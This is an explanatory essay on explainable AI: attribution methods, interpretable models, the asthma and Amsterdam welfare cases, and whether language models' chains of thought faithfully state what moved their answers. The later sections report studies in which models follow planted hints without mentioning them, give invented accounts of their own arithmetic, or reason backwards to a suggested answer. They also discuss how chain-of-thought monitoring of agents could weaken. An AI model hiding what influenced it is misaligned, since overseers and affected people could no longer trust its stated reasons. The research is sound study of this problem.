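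Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. A lender that wants to know whether a raise would help can run the model with a higher income. The researchers estimate that, when testing whether any of ten features has a noticeable effect, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases with no false alarms. This assumes that the output never jumps abruptly, whereas it does under the 12-point rule.

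### Newer tests and partial repairs

Much recent work tests attributions by removing features. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the output falls when the features an explanation ranks highest are removed, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when only those features remain. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

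A hypothetical lender deducts 20 points for missed payments or a court judgment, but only once if an applicant has both. One applicant has both and also loses 5 points for a low income. One explanation names missed payments as the most important feature, and another names income. Removing the missed payments changes nothing, because the lender still deducts 20 points for the judgment, while removing the low income restores 5 points, so the income explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. But missed payments alone account for 20 of the 25 lost points and income for only 5, so the missed-payments explanation scores better on sufficiency.

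With that caution, the tests show that attributions contain some information. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tried several methods on 100 cases with one small model. Removing the words picked by LIME and Kernel SHAP changed the output more than removing words chosen at random or by testing each word separately. But these two methods had an advantage, because they also calculate each word's share by removing words. *FairFRESH* (2026) describes a system that recommends food to households. The Shapley shares of the system's components matched the loss from removing each one fairly well (a correlation of 0.76), but the paper notes that the test and the shares used the same method of removal.

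A more independent test gave weaker results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calculated SHAP shares for 116 features inside a language model, then changed those features directly and measured the effects. The size of the shares correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and the signs of the shares did not reliably match the direction of the effects.

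The methods may give poor results partly because they run models on inputs unlike anything in their training, such as photographs with grey patches or sentences with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a second condition to faithfulness. The shares must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. A developer can meet the second condition by including altered inputs in the training data, but this doesn't help a lender that has bought a finished model.

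Correlated features cause a separate problem. Suppose the lender's data includes both income and rent, and two equally accurate models rely on different ones. A faithful ranking will put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so the explanation may change whenever the lender retrains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stay the same across such models, and put every feature in order. The obvious solution is to rank income and rent as tied.

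*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends giving shares to groups of features instead of single ones. For the applicant with 38 points, this could mean −5 for income, −20 for missed payments and −12 for the combination of the two. The total is still −37, but the applicant can now see that the lender has a rule about the combination, which the shares of −11 and −26 hid.

Even a faithful explanation may not help anybody. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations score higher on measures of faithfulness.

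### Where these methods do help

The best evidence for post-hoc explanations comes from their use in finding faults during a model's development. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it got 94% right on test messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the messages' headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier got only 57.3% right. A second version, trained without many of these misleading words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

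Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people with no training in machine learning to read LIME's explanations and delete words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total for each classifier, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. Relying on snow is also an easy fault to recognise, and a lender's model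 might have a much less obvious one, such as relying on the hour of the application.

A developer looking for faults can tolerate an unreliable explanation, because it only has to suggest something to check. If the map of the horse photographs had been wrong, for example, the researchers would have lost only a little time checking it. An applicant cannot run the model to check an explanation, and may spend years improving the wrong thing if it is wrong.

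Applicants can rely on post-hoc explanations for narrower questions, though the answers don't describe everything the model does. The lender can definitively answer "Would I have got the loan with one missed payment?" by running the model once. "Why do I have 25 points fewer than this person?" also has a definite answer if the lender says who the person is and the features don't interact.

For that reason, an explanation can reveal that a model uses race but can't show that it doesn't. In the law school example, the search returned changes of race for black students but never for white students. Someone who saw only a white student's explanation would have found no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues say statistical analysis of large numbers of decisions is probably the best way to uncover this kind of bias.

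## Models that people can read directly

The lender could avoid most of this guesswork by using a model that people can read. Anyone can see what a missed payment does in the loan formula by looking at the 10 in it, without using LIME. An explanation taken from an interpretable model is also faithful, since it is the calculation that produced the score. People disagree much more about whether the lender gives up accuracy by choosing such a model.

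### Types of readable model

The loan formula is a *point score*, a short sum with round weights. People have written such scores by hand for about a century, sometimes badly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) mentions a 1928 parole score that counted being a "recent immigrant" as a sign of risk.

A program can also work out the points from past cases. One called RiskSLIM allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10 as weights and looks for the sum that minimises

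prediction error on past cases + λ × number of features used

Here λ is the amount of extra error the developer will accept to remove one feature. An ordinary formula whose weights are rounded after training tends to be less accurate. If three features have weights of 0.4 each, rounding turns each weight into 0, although someone with all three features should get 1.2 points. RiskSLIM could keep one of the features with a weight of 1.

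A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits settles the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that finds such lists. From records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, it produced this one for predicting another arrest within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest.
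2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can see what this list does and what is objectionable about it. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record.

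CORELS scores a list of rules by adding the share of past cases it gets wrong to a penalty of λ for each rule, and looks for the list with the lowest score. With λ at 0.01, a rule stays in only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. There are too many possible lists to try, so the program eliminates most of them early. Suppose the best list so far has two rules and gets 30% of cases wrong, for a score of 0.32. If the first three rules of another list already get 30% of all cases wrong, its score can't be lower than 0.33, and the program can discard every list that begins with those rules. It finishes with a proof that no list built from the same conditions has a lower score on the past cases. The proof doesn't cover future cases or other types of model.

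A *generalised additive model* replaces fixed weights with curves. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version that also allows for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the prediction, such as the probability that someone repays, and β₀ is a starting value, like the 40 points everyone gets. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature into points, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for two features together. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which points can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds, so a total of s points means a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ).

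The curved deduction for debt would be one of these curves. The 12-point rule would be a pair term for income and missed payments, which the lender could print as a coloured grid. Unlike a SHAP share, a curve shows the effect of every value of a feature, so an applicant can see that more debt lowers the score without knowing the baseline. The *explainable boosting machine* is a widely used model of this kind. A program builds each of its curves by adding up many small decision trees that each use only one or two features.

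*Concept bottleneck models* are for photographs, documents and other inputs whose raw features mean little by themselves. A neural network first estimates a few named concepts, and a simple model then decides from those alone. The lender could use a network to extract an income of 35, a debt of 5 and two missed payments from scanned bank statements, then put those numbers into the loan formula. A loan officer who notices that one of those payments was on time can change the 2 to a 1, and the score becomes 60. But the officer can't see how the network arrived at the 2. Training the network also usually requires someone to label the documents with every concept.

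### Rudin's argument

Rudin wants organisations to replace black-box models, rather than explain them, when the decisions are high-stakes. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So every such explanation is wrong somewhere, and if one agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person who receives it can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

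An explanation can match a model's outputs and still describe the wrong process. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting rearrest, with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a formula that includes race can approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

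This argument is convincing about attempts to summarise a whole model, but less so about counterfactuals, which the lender can verify directly. Rudin doesn't think counterfactuals are enough for serious decisions, partly because someone who knows a relevant fact that isn't in the data still can't tell how much it should change the score. COMPAS, for instance, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but many may not know it is missing, which they could see if they could read the model.

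She also points out that long questionnaires make typing mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With the loan formula's three features, it is about 3%.

The next premise is that high-stakes decisions based on tables of meaningful features rarely need a black box, because an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists. The conclusion is that nobody should use a black box for such a decision without showing that it is necessary. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether interpretable models can usually match black boxes in accuracy on these decisions.

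Rudin's main example is COMPAS. On test data from Broward County, the CORELS list was right for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that readable models can match complex ones, since COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and according to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. But Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists also matched random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are too complex to follow. All these models get about a third of people wrong, so the data may contain little for a complex model to find. The CORELS list was no fairer than COMPAS, since both wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black people.

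In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict who would fail to repay a loan, then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes performed no better on FICO's data.

### Many good models, so probably a simple one

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. The *Rashomon set* consists of all models whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best model's. Because the lender has data on only a limited number of borrowers, many models may fit that data about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models.

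Suppose one in every 1,000 possible models is simple, and that accurate models are as likely to be simple as any others. A Rashomon set of 5,000 accurate models should then contain about five simple ones. The second assumption could easily be false. For example, if people repaid only when exactly one of two conditions held, no weighted sum of those conditions would predict repayment well, even if many complicated models did.

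In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that, under certain assumptions, the Rashomon set contains simpler models. This lets a developer know that a simple model exists before spending time looking for one. They also point out that many standard methods perform about equally well on a vast number of datasets, which Rudin takes as a sign of a large Rashomon set. The lender can therefore start with a quick comparison of methods on its own data. If a neural network, a random forest and a weighted sum all do equally well, it has a good reason to look for a readable model. A readable model chosen this way can still treat an individual applicant arbitrarily, as the two versions of the loan formula did.

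### What newer benchmarks show

The premise looks weaker in recent comparisons. *TabArena* (2025) presents a benchmark that ranks methods for making predictions from tables by *Elo* rating, a system best known from chess. A method with a higher rating is more likely to win against another, meaning that it makes less error on a dataset. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, and that a random forest at its standard settings has a rating of 1,000.

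In one results table, the explainable boosting machine has a much lower Elo rating than the opaque models it was compared with, even after tuning. The win rates below come from the Elo formula, and the last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, averaged over the datasets.

| Method (tuned and combined) | Elo | Expected win rate against the boosting machine | Best method's error is lower by |
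|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1,569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1,446 | 71% | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2, a foundation model | 1,414 | 67% | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,292 | – | 14.4% |

*Boosted trees* are long sequences of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, would beat the readable model on four datasets out of five, but the wins may be small. If the readable model's error were 0.100, the averages in the last column suggest that LightGBM's would be about 0.093. The readable model would be expected to beat the standard random forest 84% of the time, so it isn't a weak method.

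Opaque methods have since improved. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network that developers train in advance on large numbers of tables. Given the lender's past cases and a new applicant, it makes a prediction without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a model of this kind called TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using such models, puts their lead over boosted trees at roughly 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. A later leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), covering 99 methods and 51 datasets, gives a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular a rating of 1,957. The boosting machine's rating was 1,292, a very large gap, although ratings from different editions are only roughly comparable.

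Interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as other models, but these numbers make it hard to defend the stricter premise that they are usually just as accurate. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse where the outcome depends on many features in combination, but remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. If a foundation model were two percentage points more accurate than the lender's points formula, the formula would misjudge 20 more applicants in every 1,000. The lender would have to test both on its own borrowers to find out whether such a gap exists, since an average over 51 datasets may not apply to them.

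Some developers are trying to make accurate models more readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on some datasets and did slightly worse on another. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last stage of a foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the changed model performed about as well as existing foundation models. Suppose such a model compared the loan applicant with three past borrowers, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second failed to repay. The predicted chance of repayment would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%. A loan officer could look up all three borrowers, but the lender probably couldn't show the applicant those borrowers' files. The similarity weights would also still come from a neural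 network.

### Images and language

Rudin is right to limit the premise to tables. A missed payment means the same thing in every applicant's record, but a model has to combine a pixel with thousands of others before it means anything. She agrees that neural networks perform much better than other models on images, but thinks developers can make them more readable without losing accuracy.

Her example is a network for identifying birds that keeps small pieces of its training photographs as *prototypes*, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with the prototypes, then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. Still, a person who sees that the network matched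 two heads can't tell whether it compared their colour, shape or lighting.

Language is harder still, since no points system can summarise a letter or answer a question about it. A lender that needs a language model to read applicants' documents can use it only to extract numbers and let the formula make the decision from them, as in the concept bottleneck example. Someone then has to check those numbers, which they can do against the documents.

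### The asthma rule

Benchmarks measure accuracy on data collected in the same way as the training data. A famous case from medicine shows why that can be the wrong measure. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that another program, which was learning readable rules from the same data, produced a strange one: a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

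The researchers asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to admit would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk of death.

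The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but still decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose a weighted sum instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

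Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 of these patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model had 46 features and 56 terms, and a doctor could view each term as a graph. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. The researchers describe fixing this by either deleting the term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a term doesn't push the predictions up or down overall, because each term averages zero across the training patients.

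Suppose a patient's other terms add up to the average, about −2.2 on the model's scale, or a 10% risk of death. An asthma term of −0.4 would lower the total to −2.6 and the risk to 7%. Deleting the term would bring the risk back to 10%, and changing it to +0.4 would raise the risk to 14%. The data can't show which value is right, since they contain few untreated patients with asthma and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. Doctors have to choose the value from what they know about the disease.

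The readable additive model was also accurate. The researchers measured *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, a random forest 0.846 and a weighted sum 0.843. The additive model's lead of 0.014 over the weighted sum was most of the roughly 0.02 lead that neural networks had achieved on these data in the 1990s.

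Other graphs showed problems nobody had noticed in the original project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The heart rate graph had an odd flat stretch, and it turned out that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered 0 for every patient whose heart rate they considered normal.

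These discoveries required people who could recognise a strange graph, and few enough graphs for them to read. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees but had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk. Deleting a term may also not fully remove a problem, because related features such as wheezing can reflect some of the same pattern.

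An accuracy test would have favoured the unrepaired model, because asthma patients in the test data died less often. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that this model suits a health insurer, which needs to predict what will happen to patients under normal care. It is dangerous only when used to decide who gets that care. Patterns like this one may account for part of an opaque model's advantage on a benchmark, so that advantage can overstate what an organisation would lose by choosing a readable model.

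Rudin reports that in her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance when the data was held fixed, as it is in benchmarks. The large improvements came when the researchers read their models, found mistakes in the data and trained again.

### Who should have to prove what

Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when there is an interpretable model that performs as well. The other would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

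The ban is hard to apply because it depends on the words "the same". If a foundation model is half a percentage point more accurate, a seller can say that no equivalent exists, and somebody has to decide how big a difference counts. The reporting duty would avoid this problem by requiring the lender to try a readable model and report how much accuracy it would lose. A regulator could then ask whether the difference justifies refusing people for reasons nobody can state. This seems the better proposal now that opaque models are often slightly more accurate. Reports under this duty should also state what the accuracy figure measures, or a hospital could use the asthma pattern as evidence that it needs a black box.

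Companies have a reason to resist either law, since they can't charge for every use of a three-rule list that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of this advice and still ended up with a model it couldn't use. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might contain serious mistakes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses but not gender, nationality or age. It also consulted outside experts and gave journalists several versions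 of the model.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people at home. The model didn't reject anyone by itself. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an employee first checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, and another employee made the final decision on benefits.

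Before the pilot, the city tested the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, this first version flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, about 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, about 14 of them wrongly. The city wanted the share of applicants wrongly flagged to be equal across groups, so it counted this as bias against foreigners. The result is the opposite if the standard is the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40% for Dutch applicants and 33% for the others.

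To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for everyone else. On the test data, most of the difference between the two nationality groups disappeared.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers did, although the city had hoped for fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had reversed, making it more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each group had few applications.

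Lighthouse Reports could partly explain why the model flagged too many people. The city had labeled more than half of the training cases as deserving investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The threshold for flagging was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgment.

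None of these faults was visible in the model's curves. An official could read how the number of addresses affected the score, but did not independently know how much it should. The doctors, in contrast, knew that asthma was dangerous before they saw the graph. To find out whom the model wrongly flagged, the city had to try it on new applicants and check the results. Publishing the model let outsiders examine it, but their main findings came from counting outcomes.

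The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants. Caseworkers again decide whom to investigate. While testing the model, the city had found that caseworkers too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

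## Reasons given by language models

Unlike a points score or a rule list, a language model produces reasons in ordinary sentences, but it has no curves for an official to read or short formula to check.

Suppose a lender gives a language model the file of an applicant who has missed two payments. A loan officer has typed "I'd turn this one down" at the bottom. The model answers "refuse" and cites the missed payments. If it would have approved the same file without the officer's remark, the remark changed the decision, but the applicant won't learn that from the model's stated reason.

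### Three places to look for the reason

Someone who wants to know why the model refused can ask it, read what it wrote before its answer, or examine its calculations. Faithfulness means something slightly different in each case.

- A *self-explanation* is what the model writes when someone asks it why. It is faithful if the factors it names really moved the decision, so that changing them in the file would make a refusal less likely.
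- A chain of thought is faithful if the model uses the steps it writes down, so that altering a step can alter the answer, and if those steps describe what moved it.
- An account based on *internal inspection* comes from researchers who measure what happens inside the network. It is faithful if switching off or replacing the part they identified changes the output as they predicted.

Self-explanations are the least reliable of these because the model writes them after making the decision, and nothing forces them to match the calculation that produced it. The Dutch data protection authority does not accept them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that demonstrably used hints in a question to answer it but denied seeing any.

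A chain of thought is more promising because the software feeds each word back into the model, so the text can influence the answer. To measure how much it does, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answer differed substantially between tasks.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

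### The hint experiments

The usual test is to add a cue like the loan officer's remark to the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They used irrelevant cues, such as arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern or attributing an answer to an expert. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

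Those models wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer.

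Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same kind of test to 12 models whose parameters are public. For each of 498 multiple-choice questions, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Run it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, chosen at random.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. For those cases, have another language model judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint.

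The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Across all models, it was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently score higher, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The type of hint and the method of scoring both mattered a great deal. Young also scored the same texts with a keyword search and sent those without a match to a panel of three language models.

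| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | According to the keyword search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden labels | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "Unauthorized access to the answer key shows this answer" | 79.4% | 88.4% |

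The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor's belief, whereas the judge assesses whether the reasoning depended on it. Of the hints, this one is most like the loan officer's remark. A keyword search might count that remark as disclosed even if the chain of thought mentioned it only in passing and attributed the decision entirely to the missed payments.

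An applicant would usually see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this gap to suggest that models suppress mention of the hint, but that seems too strong, since a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns a hint.

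### Newer models and older judges

Anthropic wrote in the safety reports on some recent models that hint tests were no longer useful because the models now rarely followed hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. The researchers tested ten Claude models and twenty others. All of them still followed hints, although newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than older ones.

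All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try without using the hint, and the test would then wrongly count it as hiding its use of the hint. When the researchers dropped every question that a model ever got right without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points. Young cites a more extreme result from 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

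The Redwood researchers could not reproduce the 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8%, perhaps partly because the hints were more explicit. The Redwood researchers found that the choice of judge was another likely reason for the difference. A recent Claude model rated DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought as far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported, while an older one gave a figure close to theirs for the same texts. Nobody has a set of correct labels that would show which judge is right. A faithfulness rate therefore shouldn't be quoted as a fixed property of a model.

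Outsiders are also losing access to models' full chains of thought. Many of the newest models, including all the GPT and Gemini models in the Redwood tests, show users only a summary. Judging by those summaries, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often but rarely mentioned them, whereas the older GPT-5 mentioned them fairly often.

### Incomplete or false

The hint tests do not show whether a chain of thought that omits the hint is false or only incomplete. In the loan example, the missed payments may have had no influence, in which case the stated reason is false. Or they may have made the case close enough for the officer's remark to decide it. The stated reason would then be true but incomplete, just as telling an applicant that two missed payments took 20 points off their score is a faithful but incomplete account of the points formula.

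Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests, which check whether a chain of thought mentions a hint that influenced the answer, mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network performs many calculations in parallel, and any written explanation has to omit most of them. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed a hint test, many passed, including more than half in some models. They also found that models mention the hint much more often when they can use more tokens to produce an answer.

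Some omissions may therefore be due to chance. If each run had an independent 40% chance of mentioning the officer's remark, the chance that at least one of five runs would mention it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A lender would learn more by reading five chains of thought for the same file than by rereading one.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model might leave out a cue that influenced it because mentioning the cue may not help it work out the answer the way the other sentences in its chain of thought do. The cue can still nudge the reasoning at several points. On this view, the chain of thought is often real reasoning that the cue has pushed in one direction, not a story made up afterwards to defend a fixed answer.

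The best evidence that chains of thought are informative comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. A model can follow a simple clue, such as "I'd turn this one down", without mentioning it, but if using the clue takes a long calculation, the model has to write the calculation somewhere.

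If an agent had a harmful plan with many steps, the plan would probably show up in its written reasoning, where someone monitoring the agent could see it. This doesn't help a loan applicant much, since a single remark or a foreign-sounding name could contribute to a refusal without any written reasoning. Even for agents, this kind of monitoring may become less reliable as models become able to do longer calculations without writing them down.

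The lender can check the officer's remark more directly by running the file several times with it and several times without it. If the model refuses nine times out of ten with the remark and three times out of ten without it, the lender knows that the remark matters, whatever the chain of thought contains. But somebody has to suspect the remark first, and reading chains of thought can raise such suspicions, much as LIME did for developers, though a clean one doesn't prove that there was nothing to find.

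### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the calculation that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million components, many of which stand for something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". They traced which components influenced which others, then suppressed or replaced the corresponding patterns in the original network to see whether the output changed as expected.

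When the model adds 36 and 59, it runs two calculations in parallel. One produces a rough estimate of about 92. The other looks only at the last digits and uses something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found nothing inside the network that corresponded to it. They think this is because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learns to add by whatever internal method produces right answers.

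Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and found another method that schoolbooks don't describe. These models represent numbers as points on a spiral and seem to add by turning it, roughly as one adds hours on a clock face.

The self-explanation is a good justification of 95 because anyone can follow the school method and get the same result. If a lender's language model wrote out 40 + 35 − 5 − 20 = 50, the applicant could likewise check the sum without knowing how the network computed it. The mismatch between the explanation and the actual computation becomes serious when the reader can't check the result independently. There is no standard method for deciding whether an applicant "seems unreliable", so a false account of that judgment would be much harder to detect.

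The reason a model gives for its answer can also match the one it used internally. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found that components for preeclampsia were active before the model wrote the word. When they suppressed these components, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder trouble, which was the other diagnosis active inside the network.

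A third example resembles the loan officer's remark. The researchers gave the model a maths problem and an answer that a person had supposedly worked out. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the chain of thought ended at the new number. With an easier problem, the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the person suggested. The chain of thought looked like ordinary working for both problems.

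### The words a model has ready

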